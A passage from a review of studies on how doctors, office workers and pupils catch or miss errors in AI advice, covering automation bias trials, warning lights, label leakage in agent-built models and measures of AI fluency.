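The doctors had both medical training and AI training, and they still did much worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. That does not mean they did worse than they would have done alone. If R is the average score with right advice, N with no advice and W with wrong advice, then

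R − W = (R − N) + (N − W).

The first part is help that the doctors missed, and only the second is harm. The trial had no group without AI, so it measured only the sum of the two. A doctor who could not have solved a case alone gets it right with sound advice and wrong with flawed advice, but has not given up a correct judgement.

The gap in accuracy between doctors given right and wrong suggestions can overstate the harm from wrong ones, because it also includes the help from right ones. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, gave interns in Rotterdam six cases written as referral letters from family doctors. Some letters suggested the right diagnosis, some a wrong one and some none. In a case of twisted ovary, six of 12 interns got the diagnosis right when the letter suggested it, compared with two of 15 when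 the letter suggested appendicitis. Almost all of this 37-point gap came from the help the right suggestion gave, since only two of the 12 interns given no suggestion got the diagnosis right. The numbers are tiny, and the other five cases did not follow the same pattern.

An earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without AI, which the later trial lacked. The 58 doctors who completed the earlier trial had all trained in AI. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. In the later trial, doctors would have averaged about 57% on the cases with flawed advice if the whole drop in scores came from those cases. So if both trials used equally hard cases and the same scoring, doctors did better with flawed advice than with none. Those are large assumptions.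 For the later trial, the team picked errors it thought trained doctors could identify, so it may also have picked cases they could mostly solve.

To measure harm directly, researchers need each doctor's answer before the doctor sees the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors in dermatology, nearly half of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw the answers from CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

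In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). In another 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the doctors switched to its answer in 64%. So these specialists could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA contradicted it.

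Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, a check that AI fluency courses commonly recommend. Doctors who judged the sources differently also differed greatly in what they did next.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
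| None supports the answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When the doctors found no source that supported CORA's answer, they rejected almost all of the wrong answers but also most of the right ones. When they thought a source supported the answer, they accepted most answers, including most of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, a source that seemed supportive mainly shifted their criterion toward accepting the advice. However, the doctors were not randomly assigned to good and bad sources, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

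### What the course contributed

Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points to the planted errors, or 14, or fewer if the course made people more willing to use ChatGPT. The last possibility is plausible because BCG's consultants seemed to rely on GPT-4 more after their lesson. The doctors' course also took 20 hours, much longer than the consultants' lesson or the short AI-literacy lessons that some pupils get at school, so the results for one may not apply to the others.

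In the earlier Pakistani trial, GPT-4o raised the trained doctors' scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 made little difference in an American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the American doctors' median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. The course may explain why the Pakistani doctors gained more, but they also started from about 43%, which left them far more room to improve, and they used a newer model. Even if the course did produce the difference, it may have taught doctors to take more of the model's advice, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

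The researchers had prepared the flawed recommendations themselves, so the doctors couldn't avoid the errors by writing better prompts, and the half of their training that covered prompting was of little use. The trial therefore tested the other half, which taught critical evaluation. That teaching had a fair chance to work, since the doctors had time to look things up and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

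To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. This would show whether the course made doctors better at spotting wrong advice or only more suspicious of all advice.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu argued in a reply to the trial that "automation bias" may be the wrong term for what happened to these doctors, because wrong information from any source harms reasoning. On their view, a doctor who reads "appendicitis" may stop looking for anything else, whether the word appears in a colleague's letter or in ChatGPT's answer. Zwaan worked on the Rotterdam study of referral letters, and Rodman worked on the American trial of GPT-4.

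A further control group would show whether the doctors lost points partly because they trusted a machine or only because of anchoring, the general tendency to stick to the first suggestion. Doctors in this group would get exactly the same recommendations, errors included, but believe that an experienced colleague had written them. If they lost as many points as the doctors who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the cause would be anchoring. If they lost fewer, something about trusting a machine would be adding to the damage. The study would also need a group with no advice, to show how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from missing the help of correct advice.

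Researchers have already done much of this experiment with chest X-rays. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight X-rays. Each came with diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice greatly lowered accuracy among both the radiologists and the other doctors, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it just as much.

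That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and other evidence also suggests that doctors don't especially defer to machines. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to judge how likely a patient was to have a urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test result. The result came from either a familiar dipstick test or an AI tool, and the doctors knew that both were equally accurate. They changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third ignored the AI. However, the AI tool was hypothetical and gave only a positive or negative result, without an explanation that might have persuaded them.

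However, wrong suggestions from people do not always do harm. In the Rotterdam study, interns scored 0.51 out of 1 on average with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did list fewer alternative diagnoses when given a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Staal and colleagues think inexperienced doctors may reason through a case step by step because they have few patterns to recognise, which would make them more likely to notice findings that don't fit.

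The label may also matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the X-ray experiment that used only correct advice, reports that doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. Swapping labels on identical text also doesn't capture every difference between a chatbot and a colleague. A colleague can say "I'm not sure about this one", and doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking for a second opinion. ChatGPT's recommendations were there from the start, which may have made doctors more deferential, as may also have happened in the skin-disease experiment.

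The dispute over the name matters for choosing how to train doctors. AI literacy is largely knowledge about machines, so it should help if doctors go wrong because they trust machines too much. If any plausible suggestion would mislead them, they may gain more from listing several possible diagnoses and looking for evidence against each, as medical training has long taught.

Knowledge of the field seemed to help with the X-rays. About 28% of the radiologists answered incorrectly in both cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors, though some of them may not have known the answer anyway. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but nothing Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors within a specialty would follow wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted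 decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether warnings could help doctors catch the errors without more training. This time 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and all were offered flawed advice on three. Half the doctors also saw two warnings when they opened a recommendation. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second rated that particular recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

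To produce the rating, three language models each estimated how likely the recommendation was to be right. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also supplied the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

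Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, roughly half the loss estimated for flawed cases in the first trial. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models to give the advice, and the true benefit could be much smaller, given the width of the interval.

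The warnings may have raised scores because the reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy made doctors more suspicious of everything it recommended. General suspicion helps much more when half the cases contain errors than it would in a clinic where the model is nearly always right. The light may also have led doctors to look again at recommendations marked red and find the errors with their own medical knowledge. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, doctors were less confident in their diagnoses when those were wrong, so a red light might prompt doctors to act on doubts they already had.

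Or the doctors may have used the light as evidence in its own right. Someone with no medical knowledge could catch errors by rejecting whatever is marked red. If a doctor's own impression and the light are independent, the best way of combining them gives a sensitivity of

d′ (combined) = √(d′ (doctor)² + d′ (light)²).

A doctor with a d′ of 0.7 and a light with a d′ of 1.0 would have a combined d′ of about 1.2. The doctor's answers would improve, but once the light was gone, the doctor would be no better at spotting errors than before.

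A single difference averaged over sound and flawed cases cannot separate these explanations. If the doctors had only become more suspicious, they should have done better on the flawed cases and somewhat worse on the sound ones. Randomly coloured lights would help isolate the value of the rating, because they would draw attention without carrying information. Giving the real lights to people without medical training would test whether users need expertise to benefit. If the lights mainly direct attention, novices should gain little, because they would still not see what was wrong when they looked again.

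The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers put the mistakes into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was partly rating errors it had not made. A model may well be confident in its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar text may make the same ones. The light would then be orange or green on some of the errors that doctors most need to catch.

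## Office professionals working outside their own field

The doctors who took the AI-literacy course were doing their own job when they diagnosed patients, but many people use AI for tasks that normally belong to another occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users for OpenAI. They found that 16.8% concerned tasks usually associated with another occupation, such as a salesperson exploring customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. Most of the other messages were about generic tasks like writing emails. Among messages about occupation-specific work, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Chin and Richmond suggest that workers may need training to evaluate AI-assisted work outside their expertise.

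Two studies help show what people need to know to judge an AI tool's output. Each compared people who used the same tool for a task that was closer to some participants' fields than to others'.

### Planning and writing articles at IG

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company, on writing investment articles for its website. Twelve were web analysts, who wrote such articles regularly. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who did related work but had not written these articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

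Each person planned the structure, keywords and main points of an article, then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tool. IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average grades.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
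| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and better than the web analysts did without it. The marketing specialists also wrote almost as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists' articles scored about half a point lower. The technology specialists averaged 3.38 without AI, so the tool hardly improved their writing. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that writing took participants an average of 22 minutes with the tool and 87 minutes without it.

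Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer close the gap between outsiders and specialists. The wall's position depends on the task and on knowledge distance, meaning how far a person's field is from the knowledge the task requires. Rand compares this to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can learn another more easily than a string instrument.

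The marketing specialists' results suggest that people can judge AI output without years of practice at the exact task. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the specialists knew what good content looked like but lacked experience of writing it. Collins and Evans made a similar claim about people who have learned a field's language without practising it. But the comparison with the web analysts is rough. If half of the 12 web analysts had the tool, their average with AI comes from six people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups. The workplace publication Charter also cautioned that the sample was very small and the tasks covered only a narrow part of marketing.

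### Edits that made the articles worse

Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, use interviews with participants to explain why the technology specialists struggled. Bojinov was one of the researchers. The specialists treated their articles like technical documentation, which should be brief and direct. They cut what they saw as "marketing spin", removed the lines that prompt readers to act, and made the articles too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist, who had not fully understood the catchy openings the tool suggested, admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

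These participants rejected sound advice from the tool because they judged it by the standards of their own field. In signal detection terms, cutting a good passage is a false alarm, not a case of trusting the tool too much.

Other technology specialists apparently did the opposite. Harvard Business Review reports that many copied and pasted the tool's suggestions. Bojinov told Charter that people working in an area they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model", catching blatant mistakes at most. Copying and bad editing call for different remedies, and grades for unedited articles would show which one explains the technology specialists' scores. If the tool's unedited article would have scored about 3.4, the technology specialists added nothing to it and the marketing specialists improved it. If it would have scored 3.9, the technology specialists made it worse and should have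 left it alone.

The equal scores for planning are ambiguous in the same way. Candelon and Bojinov think even novices can evaluate a plan because plans follow a template. But the groups may also have scored alike because they all submitted much the same plan from the tool, whether or not they could have spotted a bad one.

The executives' grades followed a scoring chart from IG's head of research, so they measure how well an article met the firm's own standards. A one-page guide to some of those standards, such as a minimum length and a required call to action, might have prevented several of the bad edits. It would have helped less with tone or emphasis, which Candelon and Bojinov attribute to tacit knowledge.

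Candelon and Bojinov describe the technology specialists as "highly capable with AI tools" and recommend that companies teach knowledge of the field as well as AI skills. If that description is right, the experiment is evidence that AI fluency can't replace knowledge of the field. However, they don't report a measure of the specialists' AI skills, and a good programmer isn't necessarily good at questioning a chatbot's prose. Candelon and Bojinov also expect the wall to move as models improve.

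### Consultants checking statistics

A much larger experiment gives a more favourable picture of AI skills. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports how 487 BCG consultants did on data-science tasks in 2024. About half had GPT-4 and a lesson of 15 to 20 minutes in prompting it for technical problems. The rest had a lesson in using ordinary web resources. One task included fact-checking a chatbot's advice on statistics. On that task, the consultants with GPT-4 scored 20 percentage points higher than those without it, and only 12 points below BCG's data scientists, who had worked without AI.

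Knowledge of the subject still helped. BCG reports that among the consultants with GPT-4, those with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, including one that involved no coding. BCG attributes the consultants' success at cleaning up data partly to their having done similar work in other software, which meant they knew what a correct result should look like. On the third task, predicting football results, the consultants still fell well short of the data scientists.

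Before and after the experiment, the consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. Afterwards, those who had used it made worse estimates than those who had not, and were more overconfident about its abilities. Knowing what to delegate is part of AI fluency, and practice with GPT-4 seems to have made the consultants worse at it.

### A model that predicted its own rule

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examined in detail how a novice comes to accept a particular mistake, which neither experiment did. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company and asked them to think aloud. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Microsoft funded the study.

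The participants had 30 minutes for a data-science assignment from the company's hiring process. They had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Job candidates had been given several days for the same assignment, but no AI. The participants used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent that could write and run code by itself.

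The data described employees' working patterns but did not record who had left. The instructions acknowledged this and told participants to invent or simulate the missing record, which data scientists call the label. When the researchers tried the task themselves with a single prompt, the agent built the label from certain variables and then used the same variables to predict it, an error called label leakage.

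Suppose the agent labels someone as having left if they work more than 10 hours a week after hours and spend less than five hours in meetings. It then trains a model to predict that label from the same two measures.

| Employee | After-hours work | Meetings | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 hours | 3 hours | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 12 hours | 9 hours | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
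| C | 4 hours | 3 hours | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| D | 15 hours | 2 hours | Left | Left | Left |

The model learns the agent's rule and matches all four labels, for an accuracy of 100%. But it is right about only two of the four real employees, which is no better than tossing a coin. Data scientists usually test a model on cases it has not seen, but that would not expose this mistake, because the same rule produced those labels too. In the researchers' own attempts, the agent's models had an accuracy of about 90% or more, which is excellent on paper but almost no evidence that they were right about real cases.

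A careful analyst could keep the variables that define the label out of the model's inputs, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a label for a later one. The analyst would also have to warn that the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts real departures, which would require real records from the company.

Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of them had the leak in their notebooks without noticing it. Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts, based on participants' ratings of their own data-science experience, and six of these experts trained a model. The leak affected four of those six models and seven of the nine novices' models, but the difference means little with so few people. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

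Some novices tried to check the work by asking the AI. One designer sent only two prompts, the first pasting in the assignment and the second asking whether the prototype included everything required. It did, so that question could not reveal the flaw. A software engineer had agents criticise one another's work, which didn't reveal it either. Even the language model that Ma and colleagues used for preliminary grading sometimes missed the leak, although its instructions described what to look for. Asking whether any input had also been used to define the label might have worked better. Someone who has never heard of label leakage is unlikely to think of that question, but could copy it from a checklist.

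### Finishing the work or understanding it

Ma and colleagues also tested whether people understood what they had handed in. The test covered five points, including whether participants knew that the label was missing, how the agent had replaced it, and which variables the model used. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Only 18 people did enough to be scored, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

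Three of the eight experts scored zero, while the other five averaged about 82%. No novice scored above 60%. The experts with low scores had delegated heavily. One senior data scientist gave the whole job to three subagents (AI agents that each handle part of a task) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Experience could not help this participant catch errors in output they never looked at. The participant said "I don't verify thousands of lines of code" and described this as a normal way of working.

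On average, the novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete than the experts'. Across both groups, people with high understanding completed 30% of the required work, and those with low understanding completed 76%. Two designers completed all of the work without understanding any of it, while one of the data scientists who noticed the leak understood everything but completed only 12.5%. A manager who saw only the notebooks would probably have preferred the designers' work.

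Part of this trade-off may come from how the researchers measured understanding. They did not count questions about steps a participant had not reached, so people with short notebooks had less to explain. The time limit also mattered, because the careful experts might have finished if they had been given a few days instead of 30 minutes. Many offices, however, set deadlines that leave no time for careful checking.

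People who stayed involved in the work tended to understand it better, but involvement did not give them knowledge they lacked. The designer who trusted AI least kept reading the agent's output but could not tell which parts to doubt, admitting "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Their notebook earned 38% of the points for sound methods, below the novices' average of 50%. Another designer spent the session asking about concepts, built almost nothing, and could not recall the details afterwards.

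People who said beforehand that they trusted AI more were much more confident in their finished notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not reliably more complete or sound. They also tended to rate their own expertise higher, which may explain some of their confidence.

People's descriptions of how closely they supervise AI also poorly predicted how closely they did so in the study. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said beforehand, and none was more involved. Experts were about as likely to overstate their involvement as to understate it. However, the participants had been describing their usual jobs, and some may supervise AI more closely on work they understand.

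### Mistakes that all 20 people missed

The participants then reviewed two documents without using AI. They improved a plan for analysing how employees used Copilot, and wrote a critique of a notebook that carried out such an analysis. The instructions described both documents as the work of an AI agent. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects and counted how many people raised each one.

| Planted defect | People who raised it (of 20) |
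|---|---|
| Employees who did not use Copilot were left out of a study of who uses it | 14 |
| Only one measure of Copilot use | 12 |
| Employees grouped only by department, not by seniority | 12 |
| Bar chart used to present correlations to managers | 8 |
| Any correlation above 0.3 treated as a conclusion | 5 |
| Chart scale made tiny differences look large | 3 |
| Code did not do what the text said | 0 |
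| Text never stated that the correlations were close to zero | 0 |

People were fairly good at criticising choices that the text stated openly, such as leaving out employees who did not use Copilot. They rarely found the last three defects, which required comparing a claim with the code or numbers behind it. In one case, the results showed correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship. The accompanying text explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean, but did not say that the results showed practically none. All 20 people missed this, including the five data scientists, who knew what a correlation near zero means.

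The first five defects were easier to catch partly because they appeared in both the plan and the notebook, giving people two chances. In the notebook alone, people caught those five 28% of the time on average and the last three 5% of the time. The comparison still suggests that many errors go uncaught because nobody checks the text against the evidence, even when the reader knows enough to do so. Some of this checking takes little expertise, and a novice who looked for the number supporting each sentence might have found the missing result.

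Ma and colleagues did not count the sound passages that people wrongly criticised, so the reviewing tasks can't measure sensitivity. The counts of defects also don't separate experts from novices. The two reviews together took only 30 minutes, and someone with more time might have compared the text with the code.

Ma and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses for larger studies because the data come from 20 people at one company doing one main task under time pressure. They also defined experts by a score that averages 28 self-ratings, seven of which are about how often the person uses AI for data-science work. The experts may therefore have had more practice with AI as well as more knowledge of data science, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Self-ratings are also a rough measure of knowledge. One of the two data scientists who noticed the leak had the second-lowest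 score of the eight experts, below two product managers. Comparing AI fluency with experience would require measuring each separately, preferably by testing what people can do.

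## What measured AI fluency predicts

The strongest argument for AI fluency is that a skilled user can find errors through the conversation itself. A hospital manager who knows nothing about return electrodes can still ask where the advice comes from, point out that the answer ignores the type of operation, or notice that the second answer contradicts the first. A skilled user may also get better answers to begin with, leaving fewer errors to catch. Two large studies have looked for this kind of skill in real conversations rather than relying on people's ratings of their own ability.

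### Users who keep the conversation going

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used Dakan and Feller's framework to define 24 fluent behaviours, 11 of which can appear in a chat, such as clarifying a goal, giving examples and questioning the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which of the 11 occurred in each conversation.

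In about 86% of the conversations, users iterated, meaning they built on earlier replies to refine the work instead of accepting the first one. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluent behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users who iterated were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

Longer conversations give people more chances to do almost anything, including question the answers, so iterating may not itself lead them to do so. If it did, teaching this easy habit might help people catch errors in any field. Anthropic's figures on finished work also count against a causal link, since people can evidently put more effort into directing a model even as they put less into judging its output. When Claude produced a document, program or other finished output, users iterated more often than in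 other conversations, by 9.7 percentage points, and clarified their goals more often, by 14.7 points. But they were less likely to question the reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (3.7 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

Anthropic suggests some innocent explanations. Users may test a program outside the chat or check a document in their heads, and appearance may matter more than accuracy for some outputs.

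A more basic limitation is that the index does not record whether Claude was right. Someone who questions ten correct answers looks just as fluent as someone who questions ten wrong ones. The index therefore measures how often people question answers, which depends partly on their criterion for doubting them, not how well they tell wrong answers from right ones.

### More failures, but fewer unnoticed ones

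In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a sample of about 27,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. The conversations date from May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated the user's fluency in each one as high, moderate, low or minimal. Other models checked for failures, such as a wrong answer or a reply to a question the user had not asked. They classed a failure as visible if the user's messages showed that something had gone wrong, and as invisible if the conversation seemed to go well despite the failure. Some failures were a mixture of the two.

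The main results cover 20,969 conversations. They exclude two large batches of near-identical conversations, one of which came from a popular recipe for writing image prompts.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of task (1–5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
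| Conversations with an invisible or mixed failure | 21% | 26% |

Fluent users had more failures but noticed a far larger share of them. The fourth row is the product of the two rows above it: 0.64 × 0.221 ≈ 0.14 for fluent users and 0.24 × 0.856 ≈ 0.21 for minimally fluent users. An invisible failure therefore occurred in about 14 of every 100 conversations with fluent users and 21 of every 100 with minimally fluent ones. Fluent users still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the gap between 22.1% and 85.6% suggests.

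The comparison is unfair to fluent users in one way, because they took on much harder tasks. In Potts and Sudhof's statistical model, harder tasks made success less likely and failures less visible. With difficulty, conversation length and subject area held constant, fluency still predicted both more success and more visible failures.

The comparison reverses if mixed failures count as partly unnoticed. About 59% of fluent users' failures were wholly visible, which leaves about 19% that were mixed. With these included, something went unnoticed in about 26% of fluent users' conversations, compared with 21% for minimally fluent users. On this count, fluent users noticed a larger share of their failures, but their harder tasks brought enough extra failures to outweigh that.

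The measurement is also partly circular. The model that rated fluency read the same conversations, and it was instructed to treat refining answers as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign against it. Suppose ChatGPT gives two people the same wrong answer. One replies that it can't be right, and the other says thank you. The first reply makes the failure visible and raises that person's fluency rating, while the second leaves the failure hidden and lowers the rating. Fluency and visible failures would therefore be correlated even if skill with AI didn't help people spot errors.

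Minimally fluent users were especially likely to stop replying without having got what they wanted. Their silence is also ambiguous, because some may have recognized that the answer was useless and looked elsewhere.

Potts and Sudhof also did not measure what users knew about the subject, as they acknowledge. An operating-room nurse who has never heard of prompting would object to placing an electrode on the shoulder blade, and the objection would make the nurse look fluent in AI. Measuring AI skill beforehand, on a different task, would at least avoid judging fluency by the same behavior it is supposed to predict.

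### Teaching pupils to question a chatbot

Another way to avoid the circularity is to teach some people AI skills and compare them with others. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers to those tended to be generic or incomplete.

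When pupils used one of these poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their follow-ups also seemed more useful. Workshop pupils' answers scored about five points higher out of 20 when they had asked one, while the other pupils' answers scored no higher. The workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good, which suggests they judged the answers better. Their final scores averaged 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29 for the others.

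The evidence that the workshop made pupils better at noticing poor prompts is weaker. Pupils who attended accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts and 74.4% of the good ones, while the other pupils accepted 66.7% and 79.2%. The average d′, a measure of how well pupils told the two kinds of prompt apart, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. A pupil who finds an answer unsatisfactory may not know they can ask again with more detail, which a two-hour workshop can teach.

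The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also had to exclude another 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The faults in the answers were also the kind that a follow-up question can fix. A chatbot that gives a vague answer because it lacks information should do better once it has that information. But if it confidently gives the wrong location for an electrode, a follow-up may only produce more reasons for the same mistake, as often happened when BCG's consultants challenged GPT-4.

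In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were plausible but wrong. About half the pupils had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The rest had read only a short general introduction.

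| Text the pupils read | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| AI-literacy text | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

The increase in wrong answers rejected could easily be due to chance, but the increase in correct answers rejected was statistically reliable. The pupils had become more suspicious but showed no sign of being better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The d′ values, calculated from the percentages, are lower for pupils who had read the text, but with so few pupils the difference may be due to chance.

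Pupils' choices after rejecting an answer also suggest that they were often acting on suspicion alone. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose the right one 22 of those times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25%.

The lesson took only about three and a half minutes longer to read than the introduction, so the experiment provides little evidence about proper training. Even a short text may sometimes do better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept bad advice and to reject good advice, which would be a true gain in sensitivity. But Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust the way they trust ChatGPT.

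### Confidence and AI literacy

Pupils know little about most subjects, so adults with a better understanding of AI might outperform them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this with 246 adults in the United States. Each answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT with ChatGPT-4o open alongside, and had to prompt it at least once per question. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many questions they had got right. They also rated themselves on 31 statements about AI literacy, which covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use.

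The participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with about 9.5 in a large earlier sample of people who had no AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so on average the participants lost more points by changing or ignoring its correct answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes. The questions required no legal knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain why they scored lower than ChatGPT.

On average, participants thought they had answered 16.5 questions correctly, about three and a half too many. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so these ratings account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Critical appraisal and practical use had no reliable link with overestimation. The study's headline finding, that higher AI literacy went with less accurate self-assessment,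 therefore rests on a weak correlation with one part of the questionnaire.

For catching errors, it matters more that none of the three parts of AI literacy predicted how many questions people got right or how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The average participant was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

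Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and offered money for accurate self-assessment. Both studies have since appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) calls them the most direct experimental test available of how AI affects self-assessment.

The questionnaire is a less direct test of AI fluency because it measured people's opinions of their own skill. People who overrate their knowledge of AI probably overrate their test scores too, which alone could produce the weak correlation. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT and their attitudes to it were unrelated to their final scores, with a correlation of 0.01, even though what they did with the chatbot made a difference. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's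 announcement of the results, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. People who questioned the model might have done better than those who only rated themselves as good at using it.

### Two studies that measured both skills

Two studies have measured AI skill and knowledge of the field in the same people, and they point in different directions.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to play a homeowner who wants a lower electricity bill. Participants had to find the five best changes of habit by working with GPT-4o, which had detailed electricity-use data from a real house in Austin, Texas. The researchers' own solution involved the air conditioning, the pool pump, the car charger, the dishwasher and the water heater.

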